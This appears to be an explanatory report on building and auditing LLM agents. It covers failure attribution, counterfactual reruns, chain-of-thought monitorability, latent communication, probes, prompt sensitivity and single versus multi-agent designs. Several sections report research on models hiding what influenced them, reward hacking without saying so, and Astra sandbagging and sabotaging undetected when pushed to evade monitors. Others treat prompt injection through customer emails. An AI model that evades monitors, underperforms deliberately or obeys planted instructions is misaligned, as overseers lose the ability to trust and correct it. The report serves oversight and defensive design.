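Undecidability matters more for a tool that accepts any program. Henry Rice published a proof in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A tool can remain sound by refusing some programs or giving no verdict, but it will then fail to approve some programs that are safe. *FCP*'s translator, for example, refused 19 of 322 combinations of a program and a formal reading because the code used operations it did not support, such as rounding. For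 a short payment check, the developer can usually rewrite the code in a form that the tool accepts.

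## Do the messages between the parts show why the agent acted?

Even with a rule that has no gaps, the shop can only detect that a run has gone wrong. Suppose the agent refunds £40 on order 4471 to a customer who wrote about order 4417. Somebody then has to work out from the trace which component made the mistake, a task researchers call failure attribution. It requires less of the trace than faithfulness does, since an auditor can find the step where the wrong number first appears without knowing why the reader wrote it.

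### Finding the faulty step in a log

The usual test of failure attribution is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The runs average 9 steps for automatically assembled systems and 29 for hand-designed ones. For each run, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the task succeed. A language model then reads the log and tries to name both. The best method in 2025 found the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the exact step in only 14.2%.

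Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to several of them in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.08% | 52.38% | 67.86% | 35.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.14% | 42.86% | 67.86% | 28.57% |
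| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.90% | 46.03% | 78.57% | 39.29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.67% | 50.79% | 82.14% | 35.71% |

These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If those are the sizes, each long run changes the score by about 3.6 points, and Opus 4.8's 39.29% is 11 of 28 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

A model can also do better if it traces the error through the log instead of judging the whole log in one reading. In Deng, Zheng and colleagues' *DeFA* (2026), a model draws a graph of which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps, follows their sources and consequences along the graph, and compares the candidates. In one run, a web-browsing agent fetched a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared it with a second ranking and overlooked *Demon Slayer*,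 and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The ranking from step 12 included the film, so DeFA identified step 16 as the error, as the annotators had.

Deng and colleagues also used a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, whose labels don't depend on annotators' judgement. Its makers replayed the start of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. They kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so each of the 12,326 runs has a known cause. With the open model GLM-5.2 doing the reading, the results were:

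| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

On the older benchmark, a single reading gets within three steps of the mistake about as often as DeFA does, so the graph mainly helps to pick out the exact step from those nearby. That still matters because neighbouring steps often belong to different components. The exact step is far easier to find on the newer benchmark, perhaps because planted errors stand out more than those the model made by itself, or because some of the annotators' labels are doubtful.

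Another part of the problem is that the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded every component's full input. An agent that searched these logs identified the component responsible in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When the team removed the inputs, the figures fell to 56% and 19%. Developers should therefore log what each component receives, which is simple if their code already assembles those inputs.

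People can also reasonably disagree about which step was to blame. Suppose the shop adds a component that compares the reader's order number with the email, and it overlooks the 4471. The definition in Who&When places the fault with the reader, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the comparison component, because it was responsible for catching the mistake and the run was still recoverable until it failed to do so. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops the assumption that only one step is to blame and allows several failure-inducing steps per run. This is more useful for repairs, since the shop would want to fix both components.

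### Running the agent again from the middle

A reader of a finished log can see that an unusual message came before a failure, but not whether the run would have succeeded without it. Cemri and colleagues read traces to classify the failures of multi-agent systems, and noticed that failed checks were also common in successful runs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found a similar problem when they studied attacks on agents in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Responses from online services delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also delivered the attack in 84.6% of all the tasks the researchers could classify, so the first figure doesn't show that this route is more dangerous. After adjusting for other differences between the tasks, the researchers found no clear effect of the route in either direction.

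They argue that anyone who blames part of an agent's history for its behaviour should test the claim by changing that part. For the refund agent, a developer would stop the run just before the planner acts and save the state of all the software. She would then correct the order number in the reader's record, let the planner continue, and compare the result with unchanged runs from the same point. She would need to repeat both versions many times, because the planner's output varies even when nothing is changed.

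It is easy to leave something out when saving the state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored several copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that as well, the differences disappeared. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how much such an omission would distort a real agent's behaviour.

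When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun systems to check its hypotheses, the share of correctly identified steps rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, but reruns have also revealed effects that few people would guess from a log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment from *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) that gave a model the same wrong claim, word for word, and changed only its apparent source. The model openly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory store instead of the model's own reasoning. An auditor who considered only the wording of a message would miss this influence.

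### What a component can know

A compositional design can rule out some explanations in advance, because a component that receives only a message can use only what the message carries. Suppose the planner in the refund agent gets the reader's record, m, and has no other access to the email, e. Then for every action a,

P(a | m, e) = P(a | m)

The email affects the probability of each action only through the record. If a polite email and a threatening one lead to the same record, the planner will propose a refund equally often for both. In a prompt-based agent, one model both reads the email and chooses the action, so the threat could influence the choice directly.

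The threat may still have led the reader to record an intact kettle as damaged, but an auditor can check the record against the email. The equation also fails if the planner can see the email another way, such as through a shared memory store or a lookup tool that returns the customer's past messages with the order.

Separation limits what the planner can use, but doesn't show that the planner uses the record as a reader of the log would expect. The developer can test this by editing only the record.

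| Change to the record | Expected effect if the planner acts on its meaning |
|---|---|
| "item damaged" becomes "item intact" | far fewer refund proposals |
| "item damaged" becomes "goods arrived broken" | no change |
| the item's condition is missing | the planner asks for it |

Suppose the planner proposes a refund in 92 of 100 runs when the record lists the kettle as "damaged" and in 90 of 100 when it lists it as "intact". The kettle's condition then has little or no effect on the proposal, even if every proposal mentions damage. If a paraphrase changes the planner's choice, the choice depends on more than the meaning of the text. Rewording can also remove information that a model has encoded in its choice of words and that a human reader wouldn't notice. Limiting messages to a fixed list of values leaves the least room for such hidden information. A choice among three request types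 carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits.

A designer who limits what a component can see may withhold information it needs. Lean4Agent raised success rates by giving the steps of a failing workflow access to the earlier conversation, but that access would also let anything in the conversation influence each step.

### Breaking a question into smaller ones

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured both the benefit and the drawback of separate contexts. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In one method, factored decomposition, the model first writes subquestions, here what year each band formed. It answers them (1996 and 2004) in new calls, without seeing the original question.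 In a last call, it receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses "yes".

They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with an intermediate method, in which the model wrote subquestions but answered them all in one context. In one test, they had the model insert a mistake into the reasoning, continue from there and answer again. In another, they cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. In a third, the user suggested a wrong answer.

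| Measure | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher is more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Most of the rise in the second row appears once the model writes subquestions, even in a single context. In the other two tests, the change comes from separating the contexts, and subquestions in a single context left the model more open to the user's suggestion than ordinary reasoning did. The effect of separation fits the argument about information, because the calls that answered the subquestions never saw the suggestion. Separation did not remove the suggestion's influence entirely, and the first and last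 calls still handled the original question.

The second row has another possible explanation. The model wrote the rest of its reasoning after the inserted mistake, so in ordinary reasoning it may have noticed and corrected some mistakes. In those cases, an unchanged answer would not mean that the model had ignored its reasoning. A call that sees only its own subquestion has less chance to catch an error made elsewhere.

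Reasoning in separate contexts was considerably less accurate than step-by-step reasoning. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model answered 79.7% of the questions correctly. Step-by-step reasoning added 6.3 points to that, and reasoning in separate contexts added only 2.1. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, so the calls that received them couldn't answer. The model is now more than three years old and the tasks were short questions, so the trade-off may be quite different for current agents. The argument about information doesn't depend on the model's age, since no model can use a suggestion it never received.

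### Reasons that models leave out

Most of an agent's decisions happen inside a single call, where the model may write pages of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested how often this reasoning mentions what influenced the model's answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

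In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions where a planted clue pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the clue on more than 99% of the questions. But in five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, and the reasons it wrote instead could look sensible.

The results of both experiments count against the 2023 expectation that people could explain a language agent from its written sentences alone. They don't show that models conceal most of a long calculation, because the models could follow the hints in these experiments without working anything out, and so had little need to write about them.

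Researchers can detect misbehaviour without a full account of its causes. Monitorability is how well an observer can do this by reading a model's reasoning. A chain of thought may omit many influences and still reveal a plan to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, argues that a model needs the text as working memory on difficult tasks, so a long harmful plan would probably show up in it. The paper presents no new measurements, and it warns that further training, or models that reason in vectors instead of words, could make such plans no longer visible in the text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, and that it called the method valuable but "fragile".

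### What OpenAI found in Astra

A little over a year later, OpenAI reported a decline of this kind. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a passage of the system card which says that OpenAI measured how much the model's chain of thought revealed about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the model under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, which gave the model a reason to evade the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths.

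OpenAI also measured how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. This is a bad sign for monitoring, because a model that can change its reasoning on request may be able to leave out evidence of misbehavior. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected.

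These tests show what Astra can do when asked to hide something, not what it does in normal use. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Some of that drop could come from lower monitorability rather than better behaviour, to the extent that the flags depended on the model's written reasoning.

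OpenAI's figures are for one model's private reasoning, not for messages between components. But the same sort of model writes both, so a planner that can control its reasoning well can presumably also control its summary for the member of staff. A check that uses only recorded approvals and payments is unaffected when the reasoning becomes harder to read, but a second model that reviews the planner's explanations could become much less effective.

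### Vectors instead of words

Some developers want components to stop communicating in words. A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and updates it layer by layer before outputting the next token. Choosing one token discards most of the information in the vector. If the next component is also a language model, the code can pass it the vectors directly.

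*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system of this type called LatentMAS. Each agent feeds its last internal vector back in as its next input instead of turning it into a token, so it reasons without writing. It then passes its stored vectors to the next agent, and only the last agent produces text. On nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than a single model or agents that exchanged text, and it generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. Developers who care mostly about speed and price therefore have a good reason to adopt it.

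In the refund agent, the reader's message to the planner would become a large array of numbers. An auditor couldn't read it, and a developer who wanted to replace "damaged" with "intact" would have no word to change. The components would also be less separate. A model's stored vectors include those for the text it has read, so the reader would pass on a detailed record of the whole email, including the customer's threat and any planted instructions. The equation P(a | m, e) = P(a | m) could still hold, but we would learn very little from it, because m would now contain almost everything in e.

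The payment tool still needs an ordinary call with an order number and an amount, so a run-time check on approvals would work as before. But there is no longer a record of how the agent arrived at the call.

A related change is under way inside single models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass their vectors through the same layers several times and so do more computation for each word they write. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

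### Reading the vectors directly

If words leave out part of what drives a model, researchers can look for that part in the vectors. A simple instrument for this is the linear probe. Zheng and colleagues built probes for failure attribution with small open models, of up to 7 billion parameters, that read the Who&When logs. They took the model's vector x at the end of each step and calculated a score

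s = w · x + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on logs whose faulty step is known. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

The probes were far more accurate than the models' own answers. When the researchers asked Qwen 7B for the faulty step in the short runs, its best accuracy across three ways of asking was 14.29%, while a probe of its vectors reached 47.62%. On the long runs, the figures were 7.14% and 28.57%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information but do not output it when asked.

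That conclusion may be too strong. The probe was trained on labelled examples and the model was not, so part of the gap could come from regularities in the benchmark, such as where in a run mistakes tend to occur. These models also process text from left to right, so the vector at the end of a step can't reflect anything that happened later. But which step is decisive depends, by definition, on how the run would have ended. The probes probably detect only that a step looks wrong, not what its consequences will be.

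Zheng and colleagues also tested an intervention they call grafting. They looked for attention heads, small units that move information between positions in the text, whose attention tended to fall on the faulty step. They then added a signal for that step to other heads that strongly influence the model's answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.16% on the short runs, but only to 10.71% on the long runs. The result shows that the inserted signal can affect the model's answers, but not that the model was relying on that information before the intervention.

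Strong models that answered the question directly still did better than any of these probes. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.38% of the short runs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.29% of the long ones. Only the companies that own such models can probe them this way, because the models' internal vectors are not public.

These probes were all applied to a model that judges a finished log, not to the agent that made the mistake. A shop with an open model as its planner could use the same method on the planner itself, by collecting emails with and without threats and training a probe to tell from the planner's vectors whether a threat was present. If the probe succeeded even when the record contained no threat, the information must have reached the planner by another route. If the planner does receive the threat, the shop could weaken the signal for it and see whether the refund proposals change,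 much as it would edit a word in a message. OpenAI likewise concludes from its tests of Astra that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. A shop that rents a closed model can only edit the messages and run the agent again.

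## What does a structured design cost compared with a prompt?

A compositional design takes the shop developer time and often extra model calls, and it makes the agent less flexible. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the structure is for. Some structure is meant to raise performance, such as a second model call that reviews the planner's work, while some restricts actions, such as the check in front of the payment tool. Most comparisons of simple and elaborate agents count completed tasks, which is a good way to judge the reviewer but a poor way to judge the payment check.

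### One rule change in both designs

Suppose the shop decides that refunds under 20 euros need no approval. In the prompt-based design, someone adds this rule to the prompt. They also have to change the older line, "always obtain approval before you pay", and any worked example in which a small refund goes to staff for approval. If they miss one, no program warns them, and the model receives conflicting instructions.

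Editing the prompt takes minutes, but the shop then has to recheck the whole agent. One model reads the entire prompt, so a new sentence can affect requests that have nothing to do with small refunds. The shop repeats its old tests and adds new ones just above and below the refund limit. To rule out a violation rate above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 runs without an unapproved payment.

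In the compositional design, the payment code enforces the rule on totals, and the developer changes its condition from

`total_after <= approved_total`

to

`total_after <= approved_total || in_euros(total_after) < 20`

Here `total_after` is the amount the shop will have refunded on the order if this payment goes through. To write the condition, the developer has to settle questions that the English sentence leaves open. If the limit applied to each payment, the agent could refund €57 in three payments of €19, so she applies it to the order's total. The code has to read that total from the payment records, because a customer who writes three times starts three separate runs. The shop's prices are in pounds, so someone must also set an exchange rate. In the prompt-based design, the model makes these decisions and may make them differently each time.

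The developer then updates the formal rule:

for every order x, at every step: total refunded on x ≤ total approved for x, or total refunded on x < €20

The graph needs a new step, `small refund`, with arrows from `plan` and to `end`. The search now reaches nine pairs instead of seven, and none is a violation. Because the graph contains no amounts, she also gives the payment condition to a solver and asks for a payment that the condition permits but the rule forbids. If she had typed `>` instead of `<`, the solver might return a €50 refund with no approval.

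None of this depends on the planner, but its prompt needs the new rule too. Otherwise the agent will keep asking staff to approve refunds of €5, which wastes their time but does no harm. The limit now appears in both the code and a prompt, and someone has to keep them consistent.

The change also removes a safeguard that isn't mentioned in the new sentence. Staff no longer see small refunds, so nobody would notice if an email had supplied a fraudster's account number. In the compositional design, a separate policy on account numbers would still block that payment, whereas in the prompt-based design the shop would rely on the model to detect the fraud.

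Some upkeep problems come from the number of parts. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent delegates searches to helpers. When its answers were poor, the developers needed records of the runs to find out which part to change. Its runs also last a long time, so a software update can reach agents mid-run. In the refund agent, a €15 refund may be waiting for staff when the new limit takes effect, and the code has to determine which rule applies.

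### Rules written in prose

The wording of a prompt can affect a model in ways its writer did not intend. According to *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only a prompt's format can make a large difference to performance. A later study found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Another study, of 20 models and over 6.5 million test cases, found that paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' ranking.

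Newer measurements still find large effects from prompt wording. *AfriSyCo* (2026) found that a confident statement in the prompt pulled models towards a suggested answer by 42.5 percentage points with one style of wording and 20.1 with another. In a small test in Twi, a West African language, Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer in 70.8% of cases with the original wording and 4.2% with a paraphrase.

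Repeating a test with the same prompt doesn't reveal this sensitivity. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models on choosing the top 20 genes from the same list, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Some models made very different selections for the two prompts, even when each prompt produced almost the same selection every time. The shop's agent could likewise behave consistently over 1,000 runs, then behave differently after someone tidies the prompt's wording. The most extreme figures here come from old or small models, and none of these studies tested whether a strong agent keeps to a payment rule when someone rephrases it.

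A prompt also can't guarantee how the model will interpret its words. The shop uses "approval" to mean a yes from a staff member. If a customer emails that a manager already approved the refund by phone, the model has to judge whether that counts. The payment code changes `approved_total` only when a staff member clicks a button, so the email can't change it.

### Declared inputs and optimised prompts

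DSPy, a programming framework that Omar Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, relieves developers of much of the work of wording prompts. For each model call, the developer declares the inputs and outputs. The declaration for the refund agent's reader might be:

`email -> order_number: int, request_type: str, item_condition: str`

DSPy builds a prompt from this line, sends it to the model and converts the answer into the three fields. To improve the prompt, the developer supplies sample emails, usually with correct records, and a function that scores the reader's output. An optimiser then searches for a prompt that scores higher. It may insert successful runs as worked examples, or ask a language model for several versions of the instructions and keep the best. If the shop switches models, it can rerun the optimiser instead of rewriting the prompt by hand.

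The declaration is easy to read, and the code can reject an answer that doesn't fit it. But the optimised prompt may be harder to understand than one a person wrote, because the optimiser keeps text that raises the score, whether or not anyone can explain why. Suppose it adds six old emails as examples, and four are about kettles. An auditor can read all six without learning whether the kettles matter. A developer who shortens the prompt for clarity may lower the score, and the next optimisation may produce a completely different prompt to audit. This concern follows from how the optimiser works, but measuring how much it hampers real auditors would take an experiment.

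The optimiser can't guarantee that the agent will follow the refund rule either. If the scoring function penalises early payments, the selected prompt will probably cause fewer of them, but the score is based only on the sample emails.

Liu and colleagues criticise approaches that treat agent design as an optimisation problem, citing Khattab's work as an example. They argue that templates from cognitive science and older AI research avoid a laborious search and are easier to interpret. But *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) classes DSPy as a way to optimise prompts, separately from methods that search for new arrangements of agents. A developer can therefore combine the two approaches by taking the components and their order from a template and letting DSPy write only the text inside each component.

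### Simple and elaborate coding agents

Coding agents provide much of the evidence for simple designs. In 2024 many let a model choose among complex tools at every step. *Agentless* (2024) described a program that finds the faulty code, writes a repair and tests it in three fixed phases. It fixed 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, at $0.70 each. That was the best result for any open-source agent at the time.

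Agentless is simple but still a compositional design, because code fixes the order of the phases. The mini-SWE-agent of 2025 is also simple, but its roughly 100 lines of Python provide a command line and leave the choice of actions to the model.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares coding agents that use the same model inside different programs (called scaffolds or harnesses). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of problems solved ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the program. With the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent solved 76.8%, and OpenHands, a far more elaborate program, solved 77.6%. These results support the argument that stronger models make hand-built structure obsolete, at least where its purpose is to raise performance.

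*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) supports part of the same argument. Scaffolds written by strong models raised the average score of a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.489 to 0.764. According to the paper, a stronger model makes fewer errors for a scaffold to correct, so a badly chosen scaffold is more likely to make right answers wrong.

Scaffolds with similar total scores can solve different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on the same 300 problems, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that, with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, at least one scaffold solved each task in the benchmark CORE-Bench v1.1. Some of the gain from combining scaffolds would come from the extra attempts alone, since five tries with a single scaffold would also solve more problems than one try.

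A simple scaffold can use more tokens than a more complex one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, which has separate tools for reading, searching and editing. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

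*Harness Engineering* (2026) directly compared added structure with a new prompt in a system that started with only a command line and automatically improved its own scaffold. New tools raised the system's score by 3.3 percentage points, long-term memory by 5.6, and code between the model and the tools by 2.2. The new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points.

Known faults in the benchmarks make small differences unreliable. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind most of these percentages, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 problems audited, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The full set has 500 problems, so the gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands is only four problems. The newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, also has faults. In 13 runs, two of the scaffolds used a different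 version of a software component from the one the grader used, and the grader crashed.

### The whole procedure in one prompt

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs more directly in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They wrote flowcharts for travel booking, Zoom technical support, and insurance claims. In one design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the whole flowchart in its prompt. In the other, a LangGraph program tracked the current step and gave the same model only the instructions for that step. Each design handled 200 simulated conversations per flowchart, and a language model graded them. Conversations that scored 3 or less out of 5 for task success counted as failures.

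| Flowchart | Failures, prompt | Failures, LangGraph | Model calls, prompt | Model calls, LangGraph | Cost, prompt | Cost, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, 14 steps | 11.5% | 24.0% | 8.7 | 10.8 | $0.103 | $0.077 |
| Zoom, 14 steps | 0.5% | 9.0% | 6.9 | 9.4 | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance, 55 steps | 5.0% | 17.0% | 10.0 | 17.3 | $0.223 | $0.174 |

The prompt-based agent failed less often than the LangGraph agent but cost 30% to 40% more, because every call included the whole flowchart. When GPT-4.1 regraded the conversations as a check, its grades were significantly higher for the prompt-based agent in 11 of 15 comparisons and for the LangGraph agent in none.

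The LangGraph design used another model call at each branch to choose the next step, so the order of work still depended on a model that could choose wrongly. A mistake early in an insurance claim led to the wrong questions and then to the wrong decision on cover. Dennis and colleagues did not test a design in which code tracks the step and the model sees the whole flowchart. Their test conversations involved no payments or other tool calls, so there was no dangerous action for a program to block. They accept that orchestration may still be useful for agents that use tools, and for weaker models.

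### One agent or several

Splitting the work among several agents helps with some tasks and harms others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also talk to each other. All designs had the same tools and similar limits on how much they could reason.

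| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
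| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. The Minecraft tasks are short chains of steps in which the agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. When a team divided these steps, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked an inventory that all of them could already see. The refund agent's work is mostly a chain of steps like this.

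Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb, which is that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases from two coding benchmarks, though each case used only 20 tasks.

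The threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that range alone could put the crossing point anywhere from −0.31 to 0.66. The 0.236 estimate also loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being related. The paper still calls the threshold its most robust finding, but the term that stays significant shows only that agents score higher where a single agent already scores well.

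Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, which is much closer to the refund agent's work. They compared a single agent that had the company's policy in its prompt with a team in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. The team did worse in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. Over the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule most clearly predicted a gain.

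Each team could write at most four times as many tokens as a typical single-agent conversation, and many reached that limit. In a smaller test without the limit, the best team result only matched the single agent's, and it took 5.5 times as many tokens. The team was also built with a fault: its orchestrator never received the tool definitions, so the database agent carried out exactly as written only 25% of the orchestrator's instructions to change data. Fixing the fault raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from this team's design rather than from teamwork in general.

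Single agents also score higher on average in larger collections of results. *PACE* (2026) pools 360 comparisons between teams and single agents that could sample several answers. The teams averaged 5.1 points lower and scored higher in 24% of the comparisons.

There are clear exceptions. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that teams of small models averaged 89.1% on a type of navigation puzzle, while the stronger GPT-5.4 scored 10.0%. But GPT-5.4 had only one attempt at each puzzle, so the comparison doesn't show what it could have done with as much computation as the teams used.

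### Information that a design discards

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has read, and M a message that one agent writes from C for another. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

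where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the full text does. With the same budget for reasoning, a single agent that made perfect use of the full text would therefore do at least as well as the team.

Real models use long texts imperfectly. In the mathematical model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), splitting a task helps beyond a certain length if the errors caused by a long context do more harm than a handover does. The paper cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by making every step a separate subtask.

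The shop, however, may want a handover to leave information out, because a short record can exclude instructions planted by a fraudster. A benchmark without attackers measures only what the planner loses from the shorter record, not this protection.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* shows how the two purposes can conflict. Its researchers had one model play all the roles of a team in a single conversation. On six public benchmarks, the scores were usually similar and the cost was the same or lower. For one workflow that answers questions using several articles, the cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53, but the score also fell, from 72.1% to 68.4%. These costs are partly simulated and assume ideal reuse of earlier computation. A developer who cares only about performance may well merge the roles. In the refund agent, merging them would remove the separation between the customer's email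 and the payment decision.

Yang and Shi's study shows the same distinction. Their team of agents made about as many wrongful changes to the database as the single agent did. But the team's policy advisor could only give advice, and its database agent could not veto an order. Yang and Shi designed a version with a veto but did not evaluate it in this study. The result is evidence against relying on an advisor, but it does not show how well a program that blocks forbidden changes would work.

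### A free-running model inside a checked boundary

The shop can combine the two designs by letting a single model work freely with the policy in its prompt, while a small program controls the few actions that could do serious harm. The model can read the email, search old orders, negotiate with the customer and decide what to try next. To make a payment, it has to call a function that applies the €20 limit, checks for an approval and takes the account number from the order record. AgentSpec and Agent-C supervise free-running agents in much the same way.

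| | Prompt-based | Fully compositional | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer offers to keep a dented kettle for half the price | the model can negotiate | the reader rejects the request | the model can negotiate, and staff approve the payment |
| The agent tries to pay €40 without approval | the payment goes through | the code blocks it | the code blocks it |
| The shop changes the €20 limit | edit the prompt and repeat the tests | edit the condition, formal rule and planner's prompt | edit the condition, formal rule and prompt |
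| An auditor checks the payment rule | she reads many traces | she reads the orchestration code | she reads the payment function and the list of permissions |
| The shop wants a fixed order for the other steps | the model may depart from it | the code enforces it | the model may depart from it |

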